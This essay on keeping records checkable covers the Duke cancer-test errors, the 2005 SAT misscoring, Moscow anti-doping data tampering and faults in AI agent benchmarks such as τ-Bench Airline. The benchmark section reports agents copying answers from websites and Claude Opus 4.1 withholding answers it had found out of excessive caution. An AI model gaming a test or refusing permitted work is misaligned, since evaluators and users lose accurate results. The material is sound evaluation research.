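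Nearly three years passed between the first questions in November 2006 and September 2009, when the journal received the full account. Most of the errors were simple, and with a few labels a reader could probably have found the shifted list and the reversed groups in an afternoon. Several discoveries also depended on earlier ones. Baggerly and Coombes tried moving the cisplatin list only because they had seen such a shift before, and a reader unfamiliar with the cisplatin heatmap would have had no reason to question the one for temozolomide. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the Duke method to the NCI-60 without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

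### What happened to the trials and papers

In September 2009, NCI staff found serious discrepancies in a proposal for another lung cancer trial, which would have used six of the Duke tests, and turned it down. According to the Institute of Medicine, the NCI contacted Duke because of the statisticians' article and because the proposal mentioned trials already under way there. Duke suspended all three trials that October and arranged an outside review, but the trials resumed in February 2010. The Institute faults the investigators for a lack of transparency towards the reviewers and others.

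In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the NCI's director about the tests. Duke suspended the trials again on 23 July. It ended two of them on 4 November 2010 and the third on 3 February 2011.

The NCI had meanwhile re-examined another Duke test, which was being studied in a separate lung cancer trial but not used to choose treatments. NCI reviewers had approved that trial two years earlier without access to the data or the computer code. In November 2009 they asked for both. After receiving them, they found that the model was unstable and could not reproduce results from the approval process. The two reviews are the closest the case comes to comparing review of a claim with and without the analysis behind it, although the reviewers also had more reason for suspicion the second time.

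The cisplatin article was retracted in 2010, and the original *Nature Medicine* paper was retracted on 7 January 2011, more than four years after the first questions were raised. Duke surveyed 162 researchers who had worked on 40 papers with Potti, and expected to retract about two-thirds of the papers in whole or in part. None of the 162 had raised a concern before the university contacted them.

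Some of the warnings were in Duke's own documents. In a March 2008 grant application, Potti wrote that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the test for pemetrexed, a lung cancer drug, to assign patients to treatment. A trial that used the test this way had opened five months earlier, and its protocol described the test as validated. Baggerly and Coombes later found that this test, too, had its labels reversed. If the method worked, the reversed labels would have steered patients away from the better drug, and if it didn't, doctors could learn very little from the trial.

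The Institute did not try to establish whether anyone had acted dishonestly. Harold Varmus, the NCI director who commissioned the study, said in an interview quoted in the National Academies edition that the intention was "not to investigate wrongdoing". Someone reconstructing an analysis from published data can find that labels are reversed but can seldom tell who reversed them or why, information that an audit trail is meant to record.

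### The remedies

The Research Advocacy Network's *IOM Report* (2012) summarises the 2012 report's process for checking that the data and calculations behind such a test are sound. Developers first discover the test and confirm it on separate data. They then discuss it with the FDA before a certified clinical laboratory validates it. Doctors should use the test to choose treatments in a trial only after these steps.

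Before confirming a test, developers have to lock it down by fixing the entire calculation, including the threshold that separates "sensitive" from "resistant". The Duke group had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian cancer, so its two validations could not have tested one fixed model. The Institute of Medicine also examined whether the data, code and a full description of the calculation were available for each test. Public data and code were not enough at Duke, because neither showed how the researchers had matched genes and labels to the numbers.

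It was also unclear who was responsible for checking the work. Duke's genomics institute managed the trials outside the cancer centre's usual supervision, and the committee that reviewed their scientific merit had apparently relied on the journals' acceptance of the papers. The Institute of Medicine concluded that ordinary checks would have prevented many of the problems or caught them early. Duke's leaders told it that they still have to be able to trust the lead investigator, because no audit system can fully make up for a lack of trust.

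An audit trail for the patients' data would not have exposed the shifted genes, because the mistakes came from laboratory research that preceded the trials. Even the 2025 guideline might not cover them, because its requirement for traceable calculations applies to the analysis of the trial itself. Evaluators of AI systems who log every run could have the same gap if they adopt a benchmark without a record of how its authors made the answer key.

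Baggerly and Coombes changed how their own group works. Most of its reports now combine text with the code that produces each result, so a colleague can rerun the whole document. Each report lists the software versions and the location of the raw data. The analysts write "sensitive" and "resistant" instead of 0 and 1, and they keep row and column names attached to the numbers through every transformation. They do this because they found the most common errors occur when data and labels are stored separately. The routine took extra time to set up, but the group often recovers that time when it has to revise an analysis months or years later.

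## The October 2005 SAT scoring error

On 8 October 2005, about 495,000 students took the SAT, a standardised test that many American colleges use in admissions. About 5,000 received the wrong score. The College Board, the non-profit that owns the test, learned of the error only because two students questioned their results. It could correct the scores without retesting anyone, because the original answer sheets still existed. At Duke, by contrast, outsiders had to infer from the numbers which label belonged to which column.

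### From a pencil mark to a score

Students answered most of the 2005 test by filling in ovals on an answer sheet with a pencil. Pearson Educational Measurement, a testing company that had started scoring the SAT that year, ran the sheets through scanners in Austin, Texas. A scanner checks for a dark mark wherever an oval should be and records an item response for each question, such as "B", "D" or "blank". Software then compares these responses with the answer key to calculate a raw score.

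At the time, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question subtracted a quarter of a point, and a blank counted as zero. A conversion table turned the raw score for each section into a scaled score from 200 to 800, to adjust for small differences in difficulty between editions of the test. The three scaled scores added up to a total between 600 and 2400, which the College Board reported to the student and the colleges she had chosen.

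A scanner that misses marks can lower a student's score or raise it, because a wrong answer loses a quarter point and a blank loses nothing. Suppose a student taking a section with 67 multiple-choice questions answers 50 correctly and 12 wrongly and leaves five blank. Her raw score is 50 − 12 × 0.25, or 47. If the scanner misses four of her correct marks, the score falls to 43. If it misses four of her wrong marks instead, the score rises to 48.

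### Damp paper and faint marks

Pearson gave two reasons for the errors. The first was moisture, which the company said had made some answer sheets expand, so their ovals no longer lined up with the scanner. Tes, a British education magazine, reported that heavy rain fell in the north-eastern United States on the day of the test. The second reason was that some students had marked their ovals faintly or incompletely. A College Board official told Rai (2006), in *Damp SAT tests result in 4,000 incorrect scores*, that the scanner probably counted an answer as wrong if the student had not filled in the oval completely or had marked it slightly out of line.

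Pearson later rescanned 1.5 million sheets from October, November, December and January, and The Daily Northwestern's *Admissions officers unfazed by SAT scoring errors* (2006) reports that only October had a problem. Students presumably make faint marks every month, so something else must have been different in October. Damp paper could explain this, and the sheets would have had time to dry before the second scan.

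FairTest, a group that opposes most uses of standardised tests, questioned the moisture explanation in *SAT Score Error Cover-Up Continues*, asking where the moisture had got in and why it had affected sheets from several states and at least two continents. Ted Selker, a computer scientist at MIT who had studied optical scanning, told the Los Angeles Times in *Fixes for SAT's Bubble Trouble Face a Test* that a scanner operator had obviously missed the problem. There is strong evidence that the error arose during scanning, which was all the College Board needed to know to correct the scores, but the explanation of why it arose comes mainly from the company that did the scanning.

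### Two requests for hand scoring

A student who doubted her score could pay $50, more than the $41.50 test fee, to have a person score the multiple-choice sections. Hand scoring checks the scanner's result by a second method, because a person can recognise a faint or slightly displaced mark that a scanner misses. Two students asked for it in December. According to the Sun Journal, staff rescored their sheets in late January, and the College Board asked Pearson to investigate in early February. The College Board first disclosed the problem on 7 March, 150 days after the test and at the height of the admissions season.

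Arenson and Henriques (2006) report in *Company's Errors on SAT Scores Raise New Qualms About Testing* that neither organisation had noticed the error before the two requests. The average score would not have alerted them, because even if every student whose score was too low had lost 100 points, the average for all 495,000 students would have fallen by less than one point. Marilee Jones, the dean of admissions at MIT, objected less to the mistake than to the fact that only complaints from test-takers had revealed it. Arenson and Henriques add that students, parents or school officials had exposed almost all the scoring errors of the previous decade.

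The right to challenge a score protects the student who uses it, but challenges are a poor way to monitor a scoring system. Students tend to complain when a score is much lower than they expected and they can afford the fee. About 83 percent of the corrections were between 10 and 40 points, too small for most students to notice. One student's writing score should have been 700 instead of 690, and she learned of the error from a college she had applied to. Students whose scores were too high had no reason to complain.

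Hand scoring a random sample of answer sheets would probably have revealed the error sooner. About 1 percent of the sheets had a wrong score, so a sample of 300 would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The College Board could have checked the sample within days of the first scan, before any college saw a score. At the price it charged students for hand scoring, this would have cost $15,000. A sample of that size would probably miss a fault that affected one sheet in 10,000, so students would still need a way to appeal.

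### Finding everyone else

Hand-scoring the two sheets revealed a fault that could have affected anyone who took the test, so Pearson had to go back to the paper answer sheets and check the rest. If only the recorded item responses had survived, each missed mark would have appeared as a blank, and rescoring the responses against the answer key would have given the same wrong score.

The search for scoring errors took three rounds. The College Board first announced that about 4,000 scores were too low. A week later, it said that Pearson had not rescored 1,600 sheets set aside for special processing because of security and other questions. It then asked Pearson to confirm that it had rechecked all the other October tests, and learned that 27,000 of them had not been rechecked. *SAT Problems Even Larger Than Reported* (2006), a New York Times article, gives the results of the later rounds, and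 the figures for the first round follow by subtraction.

| Round | Sheets | Scores too low | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rescan | about 466,400 | about 4,018 | 0.9% |
| Sheets set aside for special processing | 1,600 | 18 | 1.1% |
| Sheets overlooked in the first rescan | about 27,000 | 375 | 1.4% |
| Total | 495,000 | 4,411 | 0.9% |

Neither organisation explained how Pearson had overlooked the 27,000 sheets. They contained 375 errors, well above the 230 or so predicted by the error rate in the first rescan. Even an accurate estimate would not have helped the students, because each needed their own score corrected. The College Board could have noticed the omission earlier by comparing the number of sheets rescanned with the number of students who took the test.

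The reported size of the largest known error also grew, from a spokeswoman's initial figure of about 200 points to the College Board's figures of 400 and finally 450. The test had about 170 machine-scored questions for a range of 1,800 points, so one answer was worth roughly ten points. Most corrections therefore came from a few missed answers, while the 450-point error must have involved dozens.

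Gaston Caperton, the College Board's president, defended the decision not to warn colleges in February. He said that an earlier announcement would have caused more anxiety and that the organisation had used the month to examine all the tests. It had not examined all of them, and the delay affected some applicants. After the correction, Duquesne University offered a place and a scholarship to a student it had rejected (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2006). *SAT Glitches Prompt Broader Testing Worries* (Honawar, 2006) reports that Rutgers University admitted seven students after their scores changed. At Syracuse University, 166 scores were wrong but no decision changed.

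### The 613 scores that were too high

The rescans also found 613 students whose scores were too high. The College Board left these scores unchanged and did not tell the colleges or, according to Inside Higher Ed, the students. It argued that students should not suffer for its mistake and that they no longer had time to retake the test. Caperton said the scores would have fallen by only 10 to 40 points. One would expect small errors if the scanner had missed wrong answers, since the test deducted only a quarter of a point for each one.

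Bruce Poch, the dean of admissions at Pomona College, pointed out that students with inflated scores might have taken places or scholarships from more deserving students. A group of families made a similar argument in a lawsuit against the College Board and Pearson. FairTest's *SAT Scoring Error Lawsuit, Regulatory Legislation Advance* reports that the judge thought they would probably prove a breach of contract, because the College Board had not reported accurate scores. She still refused to order an immediate correction, because it was unclear whether or how the inflated scores had harmed anyone. In August 2007 the parties proposed a settlement of $2.85 million, with at least $275 for each of more than 4,400 students, according to MPR News' *Proposed $3M settlement for wrong SAT scores* (2007).

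The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, set a stricter rule for corrections. Under the 2014 edition, scoring organisations should document their quality controls and correct any systematic source of error. When they find a material error, they should send a corrected report as soon as practicable to every known recipient who might base a decision on the wrong score. The rule makes no exception for errors in a student's favour. The College Board corrected errors of 10 to 40 points when they had lowered a score, which weakens any argument that errors of that size are not material.

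### New controls and an outside review

Pearson changed its procedure before the next test in April 2006. Answer sheets had to sit for at least eight hours before scanning so that damp paper could dry, and Pearson scanned them again 24 hours later. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *SATs OK* reports that the two scans used different machines. Pearson also promised software that would detect swollen sheets, and the College Board urged students to fill in their ovals thoroughly.

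A second scan catches faults that vary between days or machines. It is less useful for marks too faint for either scanner, because both will record a blank and their agreement will look like confirmation. Hand scoring a sample would cover that case, but none of the announced measures included it.

The College Board also hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to review the scoring process within 90 days. Education Week (2006) reports that the firm judged the process reliable overall but listed 16 "secondary risks", including possible software bugs in the scanning equipment. The firm recommended extra anchor marks, which are printed points on the answer sheet that let a scanner detect whether the paper has expanded without anyone knowing what the student meant to answer.

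The review did not determine why the October scans had failed. A spokeswoman said it was meant to find out whether the new controls worked and whether the College Board needed to do anything else. The College Board had promised to publish the report, but when it received it in late May, it at first withheld it because of the lawsuits. According to Fox News' *Report: SAT Scoring System Has Improved Since Grading Snafu*, the College Board changed its mind after a New York state senator sent a subpoena.

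### The comparison with AI benchmarks

In an AI benchmark, the model's full reply corresponds to the answer sheet, and the rule that extracts an answer from it corresponds to the scanner. One of Verma's grading rules missed hundreds of correct answers in the model's replies, just as the scanner missed marks on the students' answer sheets. An evaluator who stores only the extracted answers cannot check the original replies for such errors.

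The equivalent of hand scoring is for a person to mark a random sample of replies and compare those marks with the grader's. Running the same grading program twice is an even weaker check than Pearson's second scan, because a program with fixed rules will repeat its mistakes exactly. If the sample reveals a fault, the evaluator should re-score the stored outputs of every model the grader has marked, including those whose scores might fall. The College Board's reason for leaving inflated scores alone does not apply, because a lower score does not harm a model, and an uncorrected score misleads anyone comparing models.

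One bad scan of an SAT answer sheet can decide a student's admission, even though it barely moves the national average. A benchmark score is itself an average, so a grader that misreads 1 percent of every model's answers may do little harm. But if it misreads 10 percent of one model's answers because that model formats them unusually, it can change the ranking.

AI evaluation differs from the SAT in who challenges a score. A student remembers roughly how she answered and has a personal reason to question a low score. A model does not appeal, though its developer might, mainly when the score is disappointing and only with access to the outputs and marks. Otherwise, outsiders have to challenge the score, as researchers did for τ-Bench Airline and CORE-Bench, two benchmarks for AI agents. An evaluator may therefore never receive the kind of complaint that alerted the College Board, and could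 miss scoring errors without hand-checking a sample.

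## The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

The College Board could correct its SAT scores because Pearson had kept the answer sheets and had no reason to alter them. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory also kept detailed records. But before the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) obtained them in January 2019, somebody changed them to hide positive tests. WADA could show this partly because a whistleblower had already given it a copy of the laboratory's database.

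### From a urine sample to a result

An athlete who gives a urine sample divides it between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. The bottles have the same code number. A form links the number to the athlete's name, but the laboratory's copy leaves out the name, so the analysts should not know whose urine they are testing.

The laboratory opens the A bottle and takes small portions, called aliquots. It records who held the bottle and each aliquot, and when, and this record is its internal chain of custody. It first screens an aliquot for many substances at once. If the screen suggests a banned substance, the laboratory has a presumptive finding and tests a fresh aliquot with a method chosen for that substance. It reports an adverse analytical finding, the formal term for a positive test, only if the second test confirms the first. The athlete can then ask the laboratory to open the B bottle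 and can attend the analysis. If the B sample does not confirm the result, the finding is dropped.

Each test leaves several records. The instrument writes a raw data file, and software converts it into a chromatogram, a graph whose peaks correspond to substances in the sample. An analyst reads the chromatogram as a PDF and enters the result in the laboratory's own database, the laboratory information management system (LIMS). *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport's decision in the Moscow case, describes four tables in the Moscow LIMS: one each for screening results, confirmation results, steroid measurements and a log of every user's actions. The laboratory also reports its results to ADAMS, WADA's online database.

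An athlete facing a charge can demand the laboratory's documentation package, which contains the chain-of-custody forms, chromatograms and other records of the analysis. The athlete's expert can search it for a mislabelled aliquot or a misread peak. WADA's rules presume that an accredited laboratory followed the required procedures. If the athlete shows a departure from them that could reasonably have caused the finding, the anti-doping organisation has to prove that the departure did not cause it.

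WADA requires its laboratories to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Under the 2017 edition, technical records must contain enough information to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff must record observations when they make them, and the records must identify who did the work and who checked it. Amendments must be traceable to the previous version or the original observation. The laboratory must keep both the old and new versions, along with the date of the change, what changed and who changed it. The 2005 edition, in force when the Moscow laboratory tested the samples in this case, had a similar rule written with paper in mind. Staff had to cross out a mistake without making it illegible, write the correct value beside it and initial the change. They had to protect electronic records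 by equivalent means.

Athletes use the B sample and the documentation package to challenge positive results, but nobody asks for the package after a negative result. Similarly, students whose SAT scores were too high had no reason to complain.

### Positive tests that disappeared

According to WADA (2021), Russian officials ran a scheme from at least 2011 to 2015 to report positive samples as negative. Richard McLaren, a law professor WADA had appointed to investigate, described the method in 2016. When a screen in Moscow suggested doping, a go-between used the bottle number to get the athlete's name from RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency. A deputy sports minister then ordered the laboratory to "save" or "quarantine" the sample. If the order was "save", the laboratory skipped the confirmation test, reported a negative result in ADAMS and falsified its own database to match. Because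 there was no confirmed finding, nobody opened the B bottle or asked for the documentation.

The falsification was evidently incomplete. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA an extract of the LIMS covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. It contained presumptive findings that the laboratory had neither followed up nor reported in ADAMS. Because a presumptive finding can be a false alarm, WADA needed the raw instrument data, and ideally the stored urine, to tell which athletes had doped. Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal police agency, had sealed the laboratory for a criminal investigation, and the authorities refused access for years.

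WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with its code in 2015 and reinstated it in September 2018 on condition that WADA receive the authentic data by the end of that year. WADA had already announced, on 10 November 2017, that it was confident it held a copy of the database, and its chief investigator soon told German television that forensic work had confirmed the copy was authentic, as SBS's *WADA confirms Moscow lab data* reports.

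### Changes to the disks

A WADA team arrived in Moscow on 17 December 2018 but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on conditions of access. A second team worked in the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes from the LIMS disks, another server and 19 instrument computers. The data contained over 1.5 million files, according to The Moscow Times' *WADA to Begin Assessing Russian Doping Data* (2019). Investigators built a virtual version of the laboratory to match the different kinds of records.

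WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne then looked for traces of changes to the disks. The arbitrators accepted the following sequence of operations, and RUSADA did not dispute that the laboratory's system administrator had carried them out.

| Date | Operation | False date set on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Deleted at least 450 database backups, wrote zeros over free space on the main LIMS disk and formatted the second disk | 12 November 2015, then 11 August 2015 |
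| 1–9 January 2019 | Deleted 19,982 files and folders from the LIMS server and instrument computers | – |
| 8 January | Replaced the LIMS database with another version and deleted more than 600 database files | 23 May 2015 |
| 9 January | Deleted the databases for 2008 to 2011 | – |
| 10 January | Deleted 101 instrument sequence files and 137 PDFs | – |
| 16 January | Formatted one disk of the other server and wrote zeros over free space on another | 19 August 2015 |

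On three of these days, the administrator set the clock back to 2015, so changes made in 2018 or 2019 appeared to date from 2015. He also deleted the commands that would have shown what he had done. The false dates fell during or just after the tenure of Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory director who later exposed the doping scheme. On 8 January, the administrator tried to restore the correct date but mixed up the day and the month, which set the server's clock to 1 August 2019. The last operation in the table took place while WADA's team was in the building copying data.

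These changes violated almost every part of the ISO rule on amendments. The dates were false, many of the earlier versions were gone, and the log no longer showed who had changed what.

### Comparing three versions of the database

Deleting a file usually removes only the disk's reference to it. The contents stay on the disk until the computer writes something else in the same place, and forensic experts can often recover them by a technique called carving. Writing zeros over the free space destroys the contents. In Moscow, the administrator did this to the main LIMS disk on 17 December, three weeks before he replaced the database. The experts could still recover tables from the database he removed in January, presumably because he did not wipe the disk again. The arbitrators' findings mention no second wipe.

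The experts now had three versions to compare: the whistleblower's copy, the official database and the tables recovered from deleted files. With only two conflicting copies, they could have told that at least one was wrong, but not which. Whenever a doping result in the whistleblower's copy was missing from the official database or recorded differently there, the recovered tables supported the whistleblower's copy.

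They also recovered database backups from 6 and 9 January 2019. The earlier backup matched the whistleblower's copy and still contained incriminating results. Those results were missing from the later backup, which matched the official database, so somebody had removed them between those dates.

WADA gave three examples. In a female track and field athlete's 2013 sample, the recorded ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related steroid, fell from more than 4:1 to 2.3:1, below the threshold for further investigation. Taking testosterone usually raises this ratio. A confirmed finding of furosemide, a drug that can mask others, disappeared from the record of a skater's 2012 sample, as did a confirmed ratio of more than 7:1 from the record of a curler's 2013 sample. In the last two cases, the PDF chromatograms also showed signs of manipulation.

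The most useful evidence from the raw instrument files was that some were missing. A WADA report quoted by TASS lists 29 athletes for whom the databases agreed but the raw data and PDFs were absent. The raw files that existed were harder to interpret. RUSADA's witnesses said raw data was impossible to manipulate and the best test of authenticity, but RUSADA also pointed out that WADA's experts had no forensic means of telling whether someone had altered a raw file.

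### Planted messages

The LIMS also stored messages between staff. In August 2019, Russia's sports minister wrote to WADA that some of these messages showed Rodchenkov and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, extorting money from athletes by threatening to falsify their results. WADA's experts compared the official database with the whistleblower's copy. They found that ten of the 11,227 messages in the official database were new and three had different contents, while 25 messages in the copy were missing from the official database.

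In the whistleblower's copy, one message from 2 July 2013 was a short note to Sobolevsky from Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who ran the department that received samples. It said his department would soon hand something over. In the official database, the message with the same identification number was sent ten minutes later, from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov, and described a scheme to make samples look dirty and collect "bonuses" from athletes and trainers.

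The experts found evidence that the three messages had been altered without relying on the whistleblower's copy. They reported that when they sorted the messages in the official database by time, only these three had identification numbers out of sequence. The new texts were longer than the old ones. Where a new text did not fit in the original space, the database had split it between two places, which had not happened to any other message. The recovered log of user actions still contained the original short notes. The order in which the database had written its records showed that the changes were made between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

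The missing messages incriminated Kudryavtsev, who had testified in other cases that Rodchenkov was lying. In one message, he asked a colleague to have a particular time of receipt written on a chain-of-custody form and to pour away about 15 samples that athletes had given before travelling abroad. Chain-of-custody records are reliable only if the people who fill them in are, and these forms would have looked complete to an auditor.

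WADA's independent Compliance Review Committee concluded that someone had realised WADA would notice the missing findings and had planted the messages to blame the differences on Rodchenkov and his colleagues. If so, whoever made the changes took WADA's copy into account and tried to discredit it.

### The Russian explanation and the award

RUSADA attributed the operations to routine maintenance and an unstable system. The administrator said his predecessor had told him to set the clock back to 2015 if the LIMS malfunctioned. He said he had accidentally overwritten the database on 22 December and restored it from a backup on 8 January, and that he usually deleted unusual commands from the history to avoid running them again by mistake. Two Russian forensic experts added that the laboratory's electronic records were generally in disorder.

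The Russian side said the administrator deleted the 450 backups to free up space, but about 93 percent of the disk was already free. It described the January deletions as an annual clear-out, but the experts found no trace of one in earlier years. In a report that RUSADA itself submitted, the software company Kaspersky found no sign that the LIMS databases were unstable in those weeks. The arbitrators learned on the eve of the hearing that the administrator had pneumonia. He could not be questioned, and they gave his written statement very little weight. They also thought anyone doing innocent maintenance on such important evidence would have told WADA at once.

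RUSADA had a better argument about the whistleblower's copy. Its expert, Paul Wang, objected that WADA had provided no chain of custody for it, so nobody could rule out that it had been forged or tampered with before WADA received it. To protect a confidential witness, WADA had given RUSADA only a reconstruction and withheld some of the original files. Wang also estimated that a proper review of all the data would take 1,200 working days, far more than the timetable allowed.

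The arbitrators answered most of this by first setting the copy aside and finding that the file-system traces and recovered files alone proved enough manipulation for a breach. They then used the copy as evidence for the ten planted and 25 deleted messages. At the hearing, Wang could not explain how the copy's contents also appeared among deleted files on the Moscow disks unless they had once been in the laboratory's database. He suggested that the whistleblower might have put them there. But the last recorded remote access to the laboratory's systems was in June 2016, and nobody had claimed that an outsider got in during the weeks in question.

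In their award of 17 December 2020, the arbitrators called the changes deliberate and said that the evidence met even the strict standard of proof that RUSADA had asked for. WADA had not accused RUSADA of making the changes, and the arbitrators held RUSADA responsible only for failing to deliver authentic data. They restricted Russian participation in major events for two years instead of the four WADA wanted. WADA complained that they had not fully explained the reduction. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on manipulation flawed and one-sided but decided not to challenge the award.

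### What the second copy contributed

An organisation that holds the only copy of its records can rewrite them, including the log that is supposed to show changes. A second copy held by someone else makes later changes detectable, though it does not prevent them. The official database in Moscow was changed more than a year after WADA announced that it held a copy. Nobody in Moscow could alter WADA's copy, so the changes appeared as differences between the two.

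The arbitrators found tampering without relying on the whistleblower's copy, and WADA might have done the same, but only because the administrator left recoverable files on the disk. If he had overwritten the free space with zeros again after replacing the database, much of that evidence would have been lost. Investigators would still have found signs of a wipe, but not the deleted results. They would still have had the whistleblower's copy, but it had no documented history, and nothing on the disks would have confirmed it. The copy would have been much stronger evidence if the laboratory had routinely sent dated backups to an independent body.

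A copy also preserves any false entries made before it was taken, so its timing matters. ADAMS was outside the laboratory's control too, but it contained the negative results that the laboratory had reported, so on its own it would have supported the laboratory's false account.

A company that evaluates its own AI model and holds the only logs could rewrite them in the same way. To guard against this, it could send a copy to an outside party as soon as each run ends, before anyone knows which results will be unfavorable, or use cryptographic methods that reveal later changes without disclosing the logs. Neither method would show whether the company had left out a run or set up the test dishonestly.

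### What the comparison could not recover

WADA selected 298 athletes with the most suspicious data for further investigation. According to the report quoted by TASS, 116 of them had results that differed between the databases. Adding the 29 whose raw data and PDFs were missing gives 145 athletes, almost half the group, and 310 samples.

For the 116, the comparison could restore an entry in the database, but a charge against an athlete may need the measurement behind that entry. The whistleblower's copy was an extract of the LIMS, so it could not replace a missing instrument file. It also began in January 2012, so WADA had no independent copy of the 2011 database. The administrator deleted that database along with those for 2008 to 2010. The experts also could not establish what had been on the second LIMS disk, which contained only zeros.

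Retesting the urine could settle some cases. Russia sent WADA 2,262 stored samples in April 2019. But a sample could not be retested if the laboratory had poured it away, and WADA says officials had swapped some athletes' urine so that retests would not reveal the false reports.

WADA passed all 298 files, including the 145 affected by the changes, to the 28 organisations responsible for the athletes, according to LawInSport's *WADA hands over priority athlete cases to Anti-Doping Organizations in Russia investigation*. A source close to WADA told Inside the Games that some of the 145 could be salvaged but many would fail. The arbitrators concluded that nobody will ever know how many athletes and officials escaped detection. They ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic data, but RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over the laboratory's data, Inside the Games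 reported.

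## τ-Bench Airline and CORE-Bench: errors in tasks, scaffolds and grading

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Princeton University, describes 21,730 runs of AI agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. The test harness, known as HAL like the leaderboard itself, gave every run and task an identifier and logged each call to a model with its settings, tool calls and cost. The logs came to 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run, which was far too much to read.

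The team searched the transcripts with Docent, a program that uses a language model to read transcripts and flag any that match a written description, such as an agent copying the answer from a website. They found many cases of bad behaviour by agents, as well as faults in the tests.

### Two finds in HAL's logs

τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests whether an agent can handle an airline's customer service. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has to look up bookings in a database, change them where needed and follow a written policy. Kapoor and colleagues first used an agent that came with the benchmark. Its scaffold loads a file of worked examples into the prompt, and the file contained actual tasks from the test. The team noticed this through Docent only after spending about $1,000 on the runs.

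They discarded every result from that scaffold, and the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page records the removal and the reason in a changelog entry of 8 December 2025. The leak was visible in the logs, which contained the full prompt, but not in the final scores. Comparing the example file with the test tasks before the first run would have been an even easier way to find it.

The other finding concerned AssistantBench, whose questions require long web searches. Its prompt tells agents not to guess, and some models followed this instruction too strictly. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it was unsure whether the information was sufficient. Agents get no credit for questions they don't answer, so a cautious model could score lower than one that guessed.

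Conflicting instructions made this worse. The benchmark required an empty answer, but the scaffold's instructions called for a written one with a success flag set to "false". Some agents set the flag and explained what was missing, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. Re-scoring the stored outputs could correct those marks, but measuring the effect of the instruction not to guess would require a new run without that instruction.

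The team checked samples of Docent's flags by hand and agreed with 87 percent of 49 flags for ignored instructions on AssistantBench, 94 percent of 36 such flags on τ-Bench, and all 31 flags for agents that verified their own work on CORE-Bench. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, which would have meant reading long transcripts that Docent had not flagged.

Some faults were hard to see even in these logs. Together AI, a company that hosts models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the name, so runs from before and after the switch appear to use the same model. If an agent hit a provider's usage limit and gave up without reporting an error, the harness counted this as a wrong answer.

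### Looking for faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on HAL, later examined whether the τ-Bench tasks themselves were sound. They used logs of 13 models, the newest from late 2025, running in a simple scaffold from Sierra.

They began with tasks on which fewer than 5 percent of attempts succeeded and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. If a task is merely hard, better agents should do better on it. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the job properly gets no credit, and a clumsier one may match the key by accident. The researchers used these patterns to write a rubric for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault. They gave it to two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, together with the transcript, the policy and the answer key. The rubric has five steps:

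1. Check that the harness marked the run as a failure. If it didn't, stop.
2. Compare the agent's actions with the policy. If the agent clearly broke a rule, the failure is its own. Where the policy is ambiguous, give the agent the benefit of the doubt.
3. Compare the outcome with the customer's request. If the agent ignored a core part of it and ambiguous wording doesn't excuse this, the failure is its own.
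4. Look for a fault in the benchmark: a key that conflicts with the policy, a key that conflicts with what the database returned, or instructions with several reasonable readings of which the key accepts only one.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent passed steps 2 and 3 and a fault from step 4 best explains the failure.

The judges had to cite evidence from the transcript. According to the paper's main text, they did not see whether the run had passed, but step 1 requires that information, so it is unclear whether the result could have influenced them.

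The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine tasks the answer key conflicted with the policy, and in eight the instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had database or grading errors. Two of these asked the agent to cancel a booking whose date had passed, and another relied on a tool that was supposed to upgrade the cabin but changed only the price.

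### Three failures traced to their source

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks for their paper *SABER* (2025) and published their corrections. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. The corrections show in detail how a good answer could be marked as a failure.

In one task, a customer's flight is delayed, but he does not want to change or cancel his booking. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation. The answer key wrongly requires the agent to send him a $150 certificate, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Kirgis and colleagues found this conflict between the answer key and the policy in three tasks.

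In another task, the agent books a new flight for a passenger who is entitled to free checked bags. The answer key lists zero bags, so an agent that adds three free ones fails, even though it has broken no rule and cost the customer nothing. Both bookings are reasonable because the task doesn't specify the number of bags, but the grader checks it. Cuadron and colleagues changed the key to accept either zero or three bags.

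In a third task, a customer wants to pay for a group's tickets with several certificates. The policy allows one certificate per booking, so the agent has to cancel the original reservation and book the passengers separately. The instructions name the passengers as Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, but the answer key lists Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, so an agent that books the right people fails. Kirgis and colleagues classify the Wilson mismatch as a database error, while Cuadron and colleagues corrected both names in the key. Readers can see from a run's log that the names differ, but not who entered the wrong ones or when. Finding that out would require an audit trail for the answer key. The Duke cancer tests also lacked an audit trail for their labels.

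When an answer key and a policy disagree, the error may also be in the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses the τ-Bench conflicts to test whether agents can improve a flawed policy, and for that purpose treats the key as what the airline really wants. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a newer version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the policies unchanged. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, and one permits a workaround that the other forbids.

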